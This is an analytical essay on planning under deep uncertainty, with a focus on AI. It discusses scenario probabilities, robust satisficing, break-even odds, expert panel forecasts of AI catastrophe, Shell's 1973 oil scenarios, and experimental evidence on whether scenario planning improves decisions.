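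Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* in May 2001, arguing that the world had to assess how likely global warming was before it could combat it. People on his side feared that, without expert odds, decision-makers would make up their own for political reasons. Two of the scenarios' authors, Grubler and Nakicenovic, replied that July in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They wrote that researchers should study all the potential outcomes, "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur". According to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), the scenarios' authors thought odds would be misleading because technology and society are inherently uncertain and react to what people expect of them.

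The IPCC was already using probabilities elsewhere. Schneider had helped to write its first guide to uncertainty, which assigned probabilities to phrases such as "medium confidence" (33 to 67%). Using probabilities for some questions and not others is defensible. Scientists can estimate how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases by comparing models with temperature records that go back to 1856, but they have no such record for the energy policies of the 2080s.

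Schneider later found a way around part of the objection. *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways* (Schneider and Mastrandrea, 2005) estimated the chance of dangerous warming separately for different pathways. A government can then treat the pathway as a choice and needs probabilities only for the climate's response.

Meanwhile, people supplied their own odds for the scenarios. RCP8.5, the most extreme pathway in the next generation, descended from one of the scenarios from 2000. Its developers gave it no likelihood, but many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual" and treated it as what would happen without new policies. In its 2021 report on climate science, the IPCC still attached no likelihoods to its scenarios in general, but it considered pathways as high as RCP8.5 to have a low likelihood because of recent developments in the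 energy sector.

This history supports Schneider's warning that readers will assign their own probabilities if scenario writers give none, but it also gives his opponents some support. Cheap solar power and climate policy made the extreme pathway unlikely. An expert asked for odds in 2000 would have had to predict both, including the policies that governments adopted because the high scenarios alarmed them. One reasonable lesson is that writers of AI scenarios should at least say which ones they consider extreme. Otherwise, some readers will mistake the Take-Off scenario for the British government's forecast.

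### Does every choice imply odds?

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, think planners cannot avoid using them. The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence on climate change doesn't determine precise probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad report that he still advises governments to maximize expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values".

In the deployment table, full deployment is worth nothing after a hidden failure and an average of 73.3 points in the other three scenarios. Staged deployment is worth 40 and an average of 56.7. If h is the chance of hidden failure and the other scenarios share the rest equally, the two strategies are worth the same when

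73.3 × (1 − h) = 56.7 × (1 − h) + 40h

which gives h = 5/17, or about 29%. A similar calculation for waiting gives 70%. An agency that deploys in stages is therefore acting as though the chance of hidden failure is between 29 and 70%, whether or not anyone there has mentioned a probability.

The argument is stronger when the agency makes a second decision. Suppose its supplier offers a guarantee that costs 5 points and pays 50 after a hidden failure, and the agency turns it down. On average, the guarantee is worth buying if h is above 10%, so the agency is now acting as though h is above 29% in one decision and below 10% in the other. This inconsistency leaves it worse off. If it had deployed fully and bought the guarantee, it would have had 45 points instead of 40 after a hidden failure, and an average of 68 instead of 57 in the other scenarios.

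Defenders of robustness can accept all this and still deny that the agency has a probability in mind. Its decision to deploy in stages is consistent with any probability from 29 to 70%, and officials can work out those limits only after they have chosen. The Bayesian argument is a good reason to check decisions against each other, but the agency can't use it to find h.

### What should planners count?

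The alternative that deep uncertainty researchers recommend most is robust satisficing, which means choosing the strategy that is good enough in as many futures as possible. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad examine it, using RDM as their main example. They trace its appeal to the worry that the plan that is best under a planner's best guess may be disastrous under other estimates that the evidence hasn't ruled out.

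The rule has several versions. Planners can count the scenarios in which a strategy is good enough. They can also count the probability estimates under which its average payoff is good enough. In Starr's original domain criterion, planners count the estimates under which a strategy is the best available, not just good enough.

These versions can give different results. Suppose the agency's evidence is consistent with any probability of hidden failure from 10 to 50%, with the remaining probability split equally as before, and its minimum standard is 50 points.

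| What planners count | Deploy fully | Deploy in stages | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which the strategy is good enough | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Share of the range on which its average is good enough | 55% | 75% | 0% |
| Share of the range on which its average is the best | 49% | 51% | 0% |

The agency would deploy fully if it counted scenarios, but in stages if it counted estimates, which takes into account how large a failure would be.

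Both counts may reintroduce probabilities, because planners must decide how much weight to give each future before they can say that a strategy is good enough in "more" of them. At a standard of 55 points, full deployment and staged deployment each pass in two of the agency's four scenarios. Officials could change that result by splitting one scenario in two, even if they had learned nothing new.

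| Scenarios | Deploy fully passes | Deploy in stages passes |
|---|---|---|
| The original four | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| "Misuse grows" split into forged letters and stolen identities | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| "Progress plateaus" split into an early and a late plateau | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The first split raises the weight on misuse from a quarter to two-fifths, as if the agency had decided that misuse was more likely. Mogensen and Thorstad note that Rosenhead and colleagues admitted something similar in 1972, namely that counting acceptable outcomes gives the same answer as assuming that all outcomes are equally likely and valuing acceptable ones at 1 and the rest at 0.

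Counting probability estimates seems safer, but Leonard Savage had an objection to that too. If the agency considers every estimate from 10 to 50% equally likely to be right, it can average them, and the average is 30%. It then has an ordinary probability after all. (At 30%, staged deployment beats full deployment by a third of a point.)

Mogensen and Thorstad reply, in defense of robust satisficing, that Savage's averaging makes sense only if exactly one of the estimates is correct and the agency doesn't know which. Some philosophers think the right response to poor evidence is to hold the whole range of estimates, and that no single number within it is the true one. On this view, a count over the range measures how widely a strategy is acceptable, not how likely any estimate is to be right.

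They are not sure how persuasive this reply is, and their doubts seem justified. RAND's researchers often call the probabilities "unknown", which implies that correct ones exist. The reply also fails for the more common version of the rule, in which planners count futures, because exactly one of those futures will happen. An analyst who reports that a plan succeeds in 98% of futures should therefore say how they weighted the futures, or readers will read the percentage as a probability.

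### Why settle for good enough?

Even if counting scenarios is legitimate, planners might count how often a strategy is best rather than how often it is good enough. Herbert Simon, the economist who popularized satisficing, argued that people who search through options one at a time save effort by stopping at the first acceptable one. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that this can't justify robust satisficing, because its users compare strategies they already have.

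The philosopher Michael Slote has defended choosing less than the best, even when the best is available. A homeowner, for example, may reasonably accept a generous price when a higher one could be had with no extra effort. Applied to policy, this could allow a strategy that is worse than another in every scenario, as long as both are good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad avoid this by treating robust satisficing as a necessary condition for choosing a strategy, not a sufficient one. Planners would first find the strategies that are acceptable across the widest range of scenarios, then choose among them on other grounds, starting by removing any that are dominated.

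Their own defence is an analogy with voting, in which each probability estimate is a voter. Counting the estimates under which a strategy is best is like holding an ordinary election, where everyone votes for one candidate. Counting the estimates under which it is good enough is like approval voting, where people vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

In an ordinary election, two similar candidates can split their supporters' votes and let a third win. In the agency's range, staged deployment wins the vote for best strategy by 51% to 49%. If officials list two nearly identical versions of it, one with monthly audits and one with audits every six weeks, the versions could split that 51%, and full deployment would win. Under approval voting, each version would keep about 75%. This is a strong argument for satisficing, because officials can divide almost any policy into as many versions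 as they like.

The defence works only if the standard for "good enough" is fixed. RDM analysts often define that standard as low regret, so an option that nobody chooses can still change the result, as the supplier's contract did. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject regret as the standard. RAND's researchers prefer it because officials don't want to look foolish in hindsight, but Mogensen and Thorstad give this concern less weight. They add that a catastrophe is bad in absolute terms. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would still be a catastrophe if nobody could have prevented it, even though everyone's regret would be zero.

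They concede that approval voting may not be the best system either. Some voting methods let voters rank the candidates and need no threshold. If one of those is better, planners have less reason to settle for an option that is good enough. Planners also need a basis for any fixed standard. The agency could base one on its legal duty to pay on time, but no law sets an acceptable level of risk to humanity.

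### Should a tiny chance of extinction decide everything?

Probabilities cause another problem when the stakes are enormous. Suppose a safety measure reduces ordinary benefits by 50 points and lowers the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000. The measure raises expected value if extinction counts as a loss of more than 500,000 points. People who count all the generations who would never be born put the loss far higher, so for them a reduction of one in a billion could outweigh almost any ordinary benefit.

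There is a decent case for acting on small probabilities. A government that ignores every risk below one in 1,000 can still be in serious danger, because 1,000 independent risks of one in 2,000 add up to a 39% chance that at least one happens. Acting on small probabilities also seems less strange given that aircraft makers routinely pay to reduce them.

The main objection is that nobody can distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, although the expected loss differs by a factor of 1,000. Whoever imagines the most extreme outcome would then determine policy. Safety measures can also have extreme outcomes. An international off switch might slightly lower the chance of extinction but slightly raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and a planner who counts only the first effect will reach a confident answer without good reason.

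Leaving out probabilities doesn't solve this problem. Under maximin, an extinction scenario can decide the choice however unlikely it is, if it is on the list. Someone must then decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include, which is a rough judgement of probability. A planner who instead counts the scenarios in which a plan fails has the opposite problem, because a late payment to claimants can count as much as extinction.

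The argument over tiny probabilities may matter less for AI than it seems, because few published estimates are tiny. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. At today's population of about 8 billion, that is at least 40 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. People who reject the 5% estimate disagree with the panel about evidence, which has little to do with how to treat one-in-a-billion risks.

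### How likely is too likely?

Planners who can't agree on a probability can often agree on whether it is above or below a given threshold. The 29% that the Bayesians used to expose the agency's hidden beliefs is also a break-even probability, so officials can ask whether a hidden failure is more or less likely than that. This is much easier than estimating how likely the failure is.

In a 2004 essay, Lempert and colleagues recommend that analysts begin with a strategy that performs well across many possible futures, as in RDM, and then identify the few probabilities that would justify abandoning it. In the climate study they use as an example, only the probabilities of drastic damage and of a highly variable climate mattered much to near-term policy, so governments could ignore arguments about the others.

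The same method clarifies the dispute over access to dangerous AI. With the invented payoffs used earlier to compare resilience and nonproliferation, nonproliferation is worth more if the chance that AI could escape and restrictions would hold is more than two-thirds of the chance that AI remains a normal technology. If both sides put the chance that restrictions would leak at 30%, the first of those chances has to be above 28%, and they could then argue about whether it is.

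A break-even probability still depends on assumptions. The agency's 29% assumes that the other three scenarios share the remaining probability equally.

| How the remaining probability is divided | Hidden failure must be more likely than this to favour stages |
|---|---|
| All on "reliable and secure" | 43% |
| All on "progress plateaus" | 38% |
| Equally | 29% |
| Half on "misuse grows", a quarter on each of the others | 22% |
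| All on "misuse grows" | 0% |

The payoffs matter as much as the probabilities. If a disability charity values a hidden failure under full deployment at −100 instead of 0, the break-even with an equal split falls from 29% to 11%. The charity and the finance ministry could agree on the odds and still want different strategies, so the agency should calculate a break-even for each.

### Ranges of probabilities

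A range of probabilities is another compromise between one number and none. If the agency's experts agree that the chance of hidden failure is between 10 and 25%, full deployment is best across the whole range, so they don't need to agree on an exact figure. If the range runs from 10 to 50%, it includes the break-even point, and the agency needs a rule for choosing.

A cautious agency would compare each strategy's average at the worst end of its range, 50%. Full deployment averages 37 points there, staged deployment 48 and waiting 45, so the agency would deploy in stages. A permissive agency would accept any strategy that is best somewhere in the range, which allows both full and staged deployment. Mogensen and Thorstad object that both rules give a few estimates too much influence. If one alarmed expert raised the top of the range to 75%, the cautious agency would switch to waiting, even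 if every other expert thought 30% was too high. Before adopting a range, the agency should ask what evidence supports each end.

### Odds from expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel combines scenarios with probabilities more directly than any other project. The institute surveys scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters about AI roughly every month, and often asks them to answer assuming a particular scenario. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

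The table shows median estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The experts' estimates date from May and June 2026. The last row shows the median forecast of four leading AI models on a similar question, taken from a dashboard the Institute launched in September.

| Forecasters and assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
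| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models, no assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The Institute points to the fivefold gap in risk between slow and rapid progress. This gap lets planners see how much is at stake in the speed of AI progress without first agreeing on how fast it will be. But a world with rapid progress may also differ in other ways, such as having weaker regulation, so slowing AI down wouldn't necessarily cut the risk to a fifth.

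The estimates are still far apart. The AI models' estimate of the risk by 2050 was three times the experts', and individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The Institute argues that models deserve attention because one of them matched superforecasters on the Institute's forecasting test in July. That test has to use questions with known answers, so a good score on it is weak evidence of skill at predicting something that has never happened. The Institute also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the chance of human extinction in the next few decades at 25%.

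The panel's views are also changing. In spring 2026, experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of being as important by 2040 as electricity, a 24% chance of matching agriculture and an 11% chance of matching the rise of humans. Among those who had also answered the Institute's question nine months earlier, experts had moved up by 0.2 points on its ten-point scale and superforecasters by 0.39. In the latest published survey, from June and July, experts expected rich economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%, the Institute reports. A finance ministry could test its tax plans against both growth rates.

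Readers can easily misunderstand such odds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel in 2025, gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. A reader objected that the figures concerned only which scenario would match reality best, and the best match among three may still be a poor description. The Institute agreed to correct this in a later version of its report. The reader also pointed out that the survey had asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. If everyone expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", the survey would report 23% even if nobody thought "rapid" had any chance of winning most of the votes.

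The crime forecasts may be the most useful of these numbers for the benefits agency. The median expert expects Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and $70 billion if it is rapid, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025. Both forecasts are more than double the 2025 figure, so an agency in the United States could strengthen its fraud checks now, whichever scenario it considers more likely. The panel has not been asked about hidden failures in benefit systems, so the agency would have to ask its own experts about its 29% figure when choosing between full and staged deployment.

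## Do these methods improve decisions?

Writing scenarios, filling in payoff tables and running drills takes an agency's staff away from other work for weeks. This is worthwhile only if the agency then makes better decisions than it would have made with a forecast and an ordinary meeting. The best-known evidence that these methods might improve decisions comes from an oil company.

### Shell and the 1973 oil shock

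*Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (Wack, 1985) is an insider's account of what Shell's planners foresaw. By the early 1970s, Shell's long-range studies had concluded that the oil market would soon favor sellers and that spare production capacity would almost disappear. Wack's team turned this into four scenarios with different rates of growth and different taxes on oil. They were internally consistent and covered a wide range, but top managers could not act on them.

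The planners then studied the oil-exporting countries one at a time. Iran's reserves would eventually shrink, so it would gain more by raising prices than by pumping more oil. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend. No major exporter had both ample reserves and ample use for the money, so none had a strong reason to keep meeting growing world demand.

In September 1972 the team presented six new scenarios in two families. In the first family, oil supply was disrupted around 1975, when exporters were due to renegotiate a price agreement. In the second, the world had enough oil, and the planners used these scenarios to show managers what they would have to believe to expect that outcome. One of them depended on three "miracles": large discoveries in every region at once, exporters willing to drain their reserves for the benefit of consumers, and no war or accident that would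 require spare capacity.

Managers responded by extending scenario planning to the central offices and the larger operating companies, and by warning the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. But over the following months Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's "critical decision centers" were acting on the scenarios. In 1973 the team dropped the second family of scenarios and gave blunter warnings. It told the exploration business that it would lose most of its concessions, and the refiners that their industry would soon be growing slowly. The crisis came that October, about two years earlier than the scenarios had assumed. Wack writes that it convinced any managers who still had doubts, so some of the change at Shell was due to the crisis, which every oil company experienced.

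The work behind this success also differed from scenario analysis as planners now describe it. By 1973 Wack's team considered the disruption certain and was unsure only about its date, its size and how people would react. It kept two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too soon. This was close to a confident forecast with contingency plans. Other companies could make similar forecasts. According to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the scenario archives, BP had already predicted in a 1967 study that exporters would restrict supply.

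The same history treats the success story as partly a myth. Wack's articles and his follower Peter Schwartz spread the story, and an official company history, written by historians on Shell's payroll, helped turn the scenarios into a brand. According to the archives, Shell's planners also used scenarios to alert British and American policymakers to the power of OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, to look for divisions among its members, and to promote a future in which oil companies still had a leading role. Oil companies in general made very high profits after the embargo, so high profits at Shell would not show that its scenarios had helped.

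None of this proves that the scenarios were useless. Wack reports that Shell gave its national companies more freedom to respond in their own ways and prepared for a deeper recession than it would otherwise have expected. According to the introduction to his article, Shell also sold its excess oil in 1981, before prices collapsed, while other companies were stockpiling after the outbreak of the Iran-Iraq war. The sale is better evidence than profits because Shell acted differently from its rivals, but it is only one decision, and managers might have made it for other reasons.

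Shell's managers did not always value the method. Wilkinson, a former member of Shell's scenario team, and Kupers, a former Shell executive, interviewed almost all of the team's surviving veterans for *Living in the Futures* (2013). They report that Shell nearly closed the team at least three times and that top managers largely ignored its scenarios in the 1980s. Shell's results in that decade therefore provide little evidence for or against the method.

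### Do scenarios cure overconfidence?

Experiments are rare, but they avoid some of these problems by comparing people who use scenarios with people who don't. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, cite a count of 23 approaches to creating scenarios and note that researchers have tested few of them. Some scholars distrust experiments here because a laboratory removes the complexity that scenarios are meant to help with. Derbyshire and his colleagues answer that the field needs both case studies, which can show how a process unfolds, and experiments, which can show whether a part of it has any effect.

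Much of the early research was on whether scenarios make people less sure of their estimates. In *Multiple scenario development*, Schoemaker (1993) had MBA students give ranges for quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share. They gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, which is an improvement if people's ranges are usually too narrow. Schoemaker suggested that a detailed story makes an outcome seem more likely than it is, and that this bias offsets another, people's tendency to ignore outcomes they don't expect.

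Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, got nearly the opposite result to Schoemaker's. They gave 186 psychology students one scenario, two scenarios or none, then asked for forecasts over the next 50 years on subjects such as world population. Students who had read any scenario were more confident than those who had read none. Two differences between the studies could explain this: Schoemaker's students chose issues they knew about, and his study, unlike Kuhn and Sniezek's, had no control group.

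The evidence for Schoemaker's explanation is also weak. Derbyshire and his colleagues report that they could not reproduce his findings in a similar experiment. In a reply to Schoemaker, Derbyshire (2023) agrees that the 1993 paper never tested the explanation directly.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported a different side effect in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. After experts had imagined several scenarios in detail, the probabilities they gave to competing outcomes added up to more than one, which cannot be right if only one of the outcomes can happen.

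The benefits agency could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its officials give its four deployment scenarios chances of 40, 30, 20 and 10%. After spending a day on each scenario, they find all of them more believable and raise the figures to 45, 35, 30 and 20%, which add up to 130%. If each scenario would cost £10 million to deal with, the expected cost appears to be £13 million, although exactly one scenario will happen and it will cost £10 million. Officials can correct the total by dividing each figure by 1.3, but only if somebody adds them up. Tetlock's result is a good reason to collect probabilities before a workshop as well as after it.

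### What happens to experts' choices

Confidence is only an indirect measure, because a planner can become less sure and still choose the same plan. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, also looked at recommendations. They ran three workshops in which company executives, public planners and other specialists advised American transport agencies on real investments, such as highways, rail lines and ports. The agencies planned to use the advice. Each expert completed a questionnaire, spent the morning on one scenario, and heard in the afternoon how the investments had fared in the others.

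In the second study, at an ocean port, experts changed 198 of 285 judgements by the end of the day. Each judgement covered both the recommendation and the expert's confidence in it. Average confidence rose only from 81.1% to 81.4%, and the first study also found no significant overall change. The scenarios therefore appeared to change individual judgements without making experts more or less confident overall.

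The direction of the changes depended on the scenario. When experts at the port changed their view of an investment, they became more favourable 63% of the time if their group had found it useful in its scenario, and less favourable 69% of the time if their group had found it wasteful. An official who spent a morning working on the Open Frontier scenario would probably become keener on caseworkers, while a colleague who spent it on Augmented Growth would probably become keener on AI agents. This gives the people who choose the scenarios considerable influence over the advice.

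After one scenario, experts who were already certain changed about 36% of their judgements in both studies, while experts who were less sure changed about 70% or more. Part of this gap may be an artefact, since someone who already supports a project with complete certainty cannot become more favourable. But the gap suggests that a workshop would have the least effect on officials who have already made up their minds about AI.

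The third study comes closest to testing whether scenarios lead to more adaptable plans. At a federal agency, 27 experts chose among four ways to invest in each of 13 types of infrastructure, from committing to specific projects to setting money aside and deciding later.

| Investment strategy | Before the workshop | After all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Commit to specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
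| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 12% | 23% |
| 4: Set funds aside (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

The shift is substantial for one day's work, although half of the choices still went to the least flexible strategy. None of the three studies had a control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice. Some experts would have changed their answers on a second questionnaire anyway, and a day of discussion with well-informed strangers might have changed minds without any scenarios. It is harder for these two effects to explain why the direction of the changes was linked to the scenario, but pressure to agree with the group could be part of the reason.

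### Better choices or just more cautious ones?

Two experiments compared scenarios with another planning aid. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. An official with this bias might approve AI agents that "decide 94% of claims correctly" and reject agents that "get 6% wrong". Scenario planning reduced the bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. The framing result is stronger evidence, because the students rated the quality of their decisions themselves.

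*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared scenarios with forecasts, the most important comparison for robustness analysis. Participants used a computer tool to explore a large set of options and recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future. One group's tool presented scenarios and the other's presented forecasts. The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often, apparently because its members paid more attention to the worst futures.

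The experiment is good evidence that the way analysts present uncertainty can change a choice. Whether the new choice is better depends on the odds. In the agency's deployment table, an official who concentrates on hidden failure will prefer staged deployment to full deployment. Staged deployment scores six points higher on average if the chance of hidden failure is 40%, but 11 points lower if it is 10%. People who already think robust strategies are best will see the experiment as a success for scenarios, while those who trust the forecasts could describe the same result as excessive fear of bad outcomes.

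Scenarios can also make decisions worse in tasks with a known right answer. In a production-planning experiment, participants given best-case and worst-case scenarios along with past sales figures made less accurate forecasts, and production decisions further from the optimum, than participants given only the sales figures. Those with scenarios seemed to focus on whichever one fitted the latest sales figure and discount the other. A planner could react to AI news in the same way, focusing on the Take-Off scenario after a breakthrough and on Slow Burn after a disappointing product.

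A newer experiment raises doubts about the word "plausible", on which the method relies. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate extreme outcomes for either further coronavirus waves or the housing market in Britain. They asked some participants for extremes that were still "probable", some for ones that were still "plausible", and others for "surprising" ones. The first two groups gave similar answers, and the third gave more extreme ones.

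If people hear "plausible" and "probable" as nearly the same, plausibility is not the looser test that scenario builders intend it to be. That could help explain why AI has already exceeded part of the British government's lowest scenario for 2030. Asking for surprising outcomes is an easy remedy, but wider extremes are not necessarily more accurate, and the experiment tested individuals at one step of the process, not a full workshop.

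The participants in these experiments considered company profits, ports and fish, not AI. A senior official who has strong views on AI and must satisfy a minister may respond differently.

### The pandemic Britain planned for

Before COVID-19, the UK government had long focused its pandemic preparations on influenza. In its first report, published in July 2024, the official COVID-19 inquiry concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic and criticized the government's reliance on a single scenario.

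Influenza was a sensible scenario to include, but planners assumed the government could do little to stop it, so they concentrated on coping with large numbers of sick and dying people. This gave officials much less reason to build mass testing and contact tracing, which are more useful against a disease they can slow down.

The government already had a second scenario, so having one was not enough. Its 2017 public risk register listed new infectious diseases separately from influenza, but put the death toll of an outbreak at up to 100. Preparations for a threat of that size could not compete for funding with preparations for an influenza pandemic. In 2016, officials had also rehearsed the response to an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by another coronavirus. The inquiry found that the government had not learned enough from its past exercises.

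Invented payoffs show when a wider set would have changed spending. Suppose a health ministry can afford only one of two preparations.

| Preparation | Influenza pandemic | Severe disease that spreads without symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile of influenza drugs | 80 | 10 |
| Laboratories and contact tracers | 60 | 70 |

If the ministry considers only the first scenario, it buys the stockpile. If it considers both and uses minimax regret, it chooses the laboratories, because their largest regret is 20 points, compared with 60 for the stockpile. But a ministry that maximized the probability-weighted average would still buy the stockpile if it thought the next pandemic was more than 75% likely to be influenza, and many experts before 2020 might have said so. A wider set of scenarios would therefore have changed spending only if the second disease was severe enough to matter and officials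 used a rule that gave it weight. It would at least have prompted somebody to ask how useful the stockpile would be against a different virus.

Planning for AI could easily have the same weakness. A government might list both misuse and loss of control in its risk register but describe loss of control as a minor incident, as Britain did with new diseases. The register would look complete, but the government would spend all its money preparing for misuse.

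### Have AI scenarios changed a decision?

Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, wants departments to use its AI scenarios for 2030 as a shared baseline for long-term planning, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). The scenarios come with six suggested exercises, such as asking how officials would meet their objectives in each scenario or stress testing a plan to see where it fails. The article, published in July, describes these intended uses but gives no example of a policy that a department had changed because of the scenarios.

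The health department's version of the scenarios is evidence that they were used. Its officials thought the set worth adapting and chose which futures to keep. To show that the exercise influenced a decision, the department would have to identify something it bought, cancelled or postponed as a result. Five months is a short time for such an effect to appear, since departments often set their budgets more than a year ahead.

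In May 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it became dangerous, Vance worried that China would not pause too. A scenario can therefore reach the top of a government within weeks of publication, but concern about China was already common in Washington, so his answer does not show that the scenario changed his mind.

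A scenario could also influence readers in ways its writers did not want. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the race with China leads to extinction, and in the other, the American side averts it by slowing down while it is still ahead. A reader who finds the Chinese rival convincing but doubts that America can slow down without falling behind might conclude that it should go faster. If success were measured by the number of important readers, this reader would still count towards it.

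The cases with the best evidence of a changed decision still have little or no evidence of a better result.

| Case | Did people use the scenarios? | Did a decision change? | Was the result better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell, 1972–73 | Yes, though at most a third of decision centres acted before the embargo | Yes, by Wack's account | Hard to separate from the rise in oil prices |
| Southern California water agency | Yes | Yes, it revised its plan | Yes, but only in the model |
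| American transport workshops | Yes | Experts changed their recommendations | Unknown |
| UK AI scenarios | Yes, at least in the health department | Not yet shown | Too early to tell |
| *AI 2027* | Vance and many others read it | Not shown | Unknown |

Surveys of companies also don't establish that scenario planning improves decisions. Wilkinson and Kupers cite one in which 65% of companies expected to use it in 2011. This shows that managers like the method or feel they ought to use it. Phadnis and colleagues discuss another study that linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits, but successful companies may have more money to spend on planners.

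### Judging a decision when the future happens once

A good decision can have a bad result, and planners usually see only one result. If the agency's deployment table has a 40% chance of hidden failure and a 20% chance of each of the other scenarios, deployment in stages is the better choice on average, with 50 points against 44. But full deployment scores higher if the agents turn out to be reliable or progress plateaus. There is a 40% chance of this, and an auditor who judged the agency by its result alone would then wrongly tell it that it should have chosen full deployment.

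Success is just as hard to recognize, because if the agency's checks prevent a hidden failure, nobody will know whether it would otherwise have happened. Phadnis and colleagues add that these methods are hard to study in practice because organizations use scenarios in highly individual ways and companies rarely publish their strategies. Even a large sample of companies may therefore mix very different methods under one name.

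Evaluators can get around the first problem by studying many similar decisions. If 200 local benefits offices were deciding how to introduce AI agents, a government could randomly give half of them scenarios and the other half forecasts, then compare their plans, error rates and costs several years later. Luck would only partly average out, because the same national events would affect every office. For example, if AI progress stalled, caution could look unwise in all of them.

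A shorter trial could at least measure choices. Suppose 40% of officials who read forecasts would choose staged deployment, and scenarios would raise this to 60%. Researchers would need about 95 officials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting that many middle managers is feasible, though recruiting that many permanent secretaries would be difficult. They could also test whether the effect lasts, since Phadnis and colleagues do not know how long it persists once experts return to their ordinary work.

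Evaluators cannot average over many outcomes for catastrophic risks, so they have to judge preparation instead. They can check whether a scenario exercise led a department to remove a hidden assumption, set a trigger or reserve staff, and then test those changes in a drill. The easiest improvement would be for departments to write down what they intend to do before anyone sees the scenarios, as in the transport workshops. The benefits agency, for example, could seal its preferred deployment plan and budget before the workshop, then compare them with the plan and budget it prefers afterwards.
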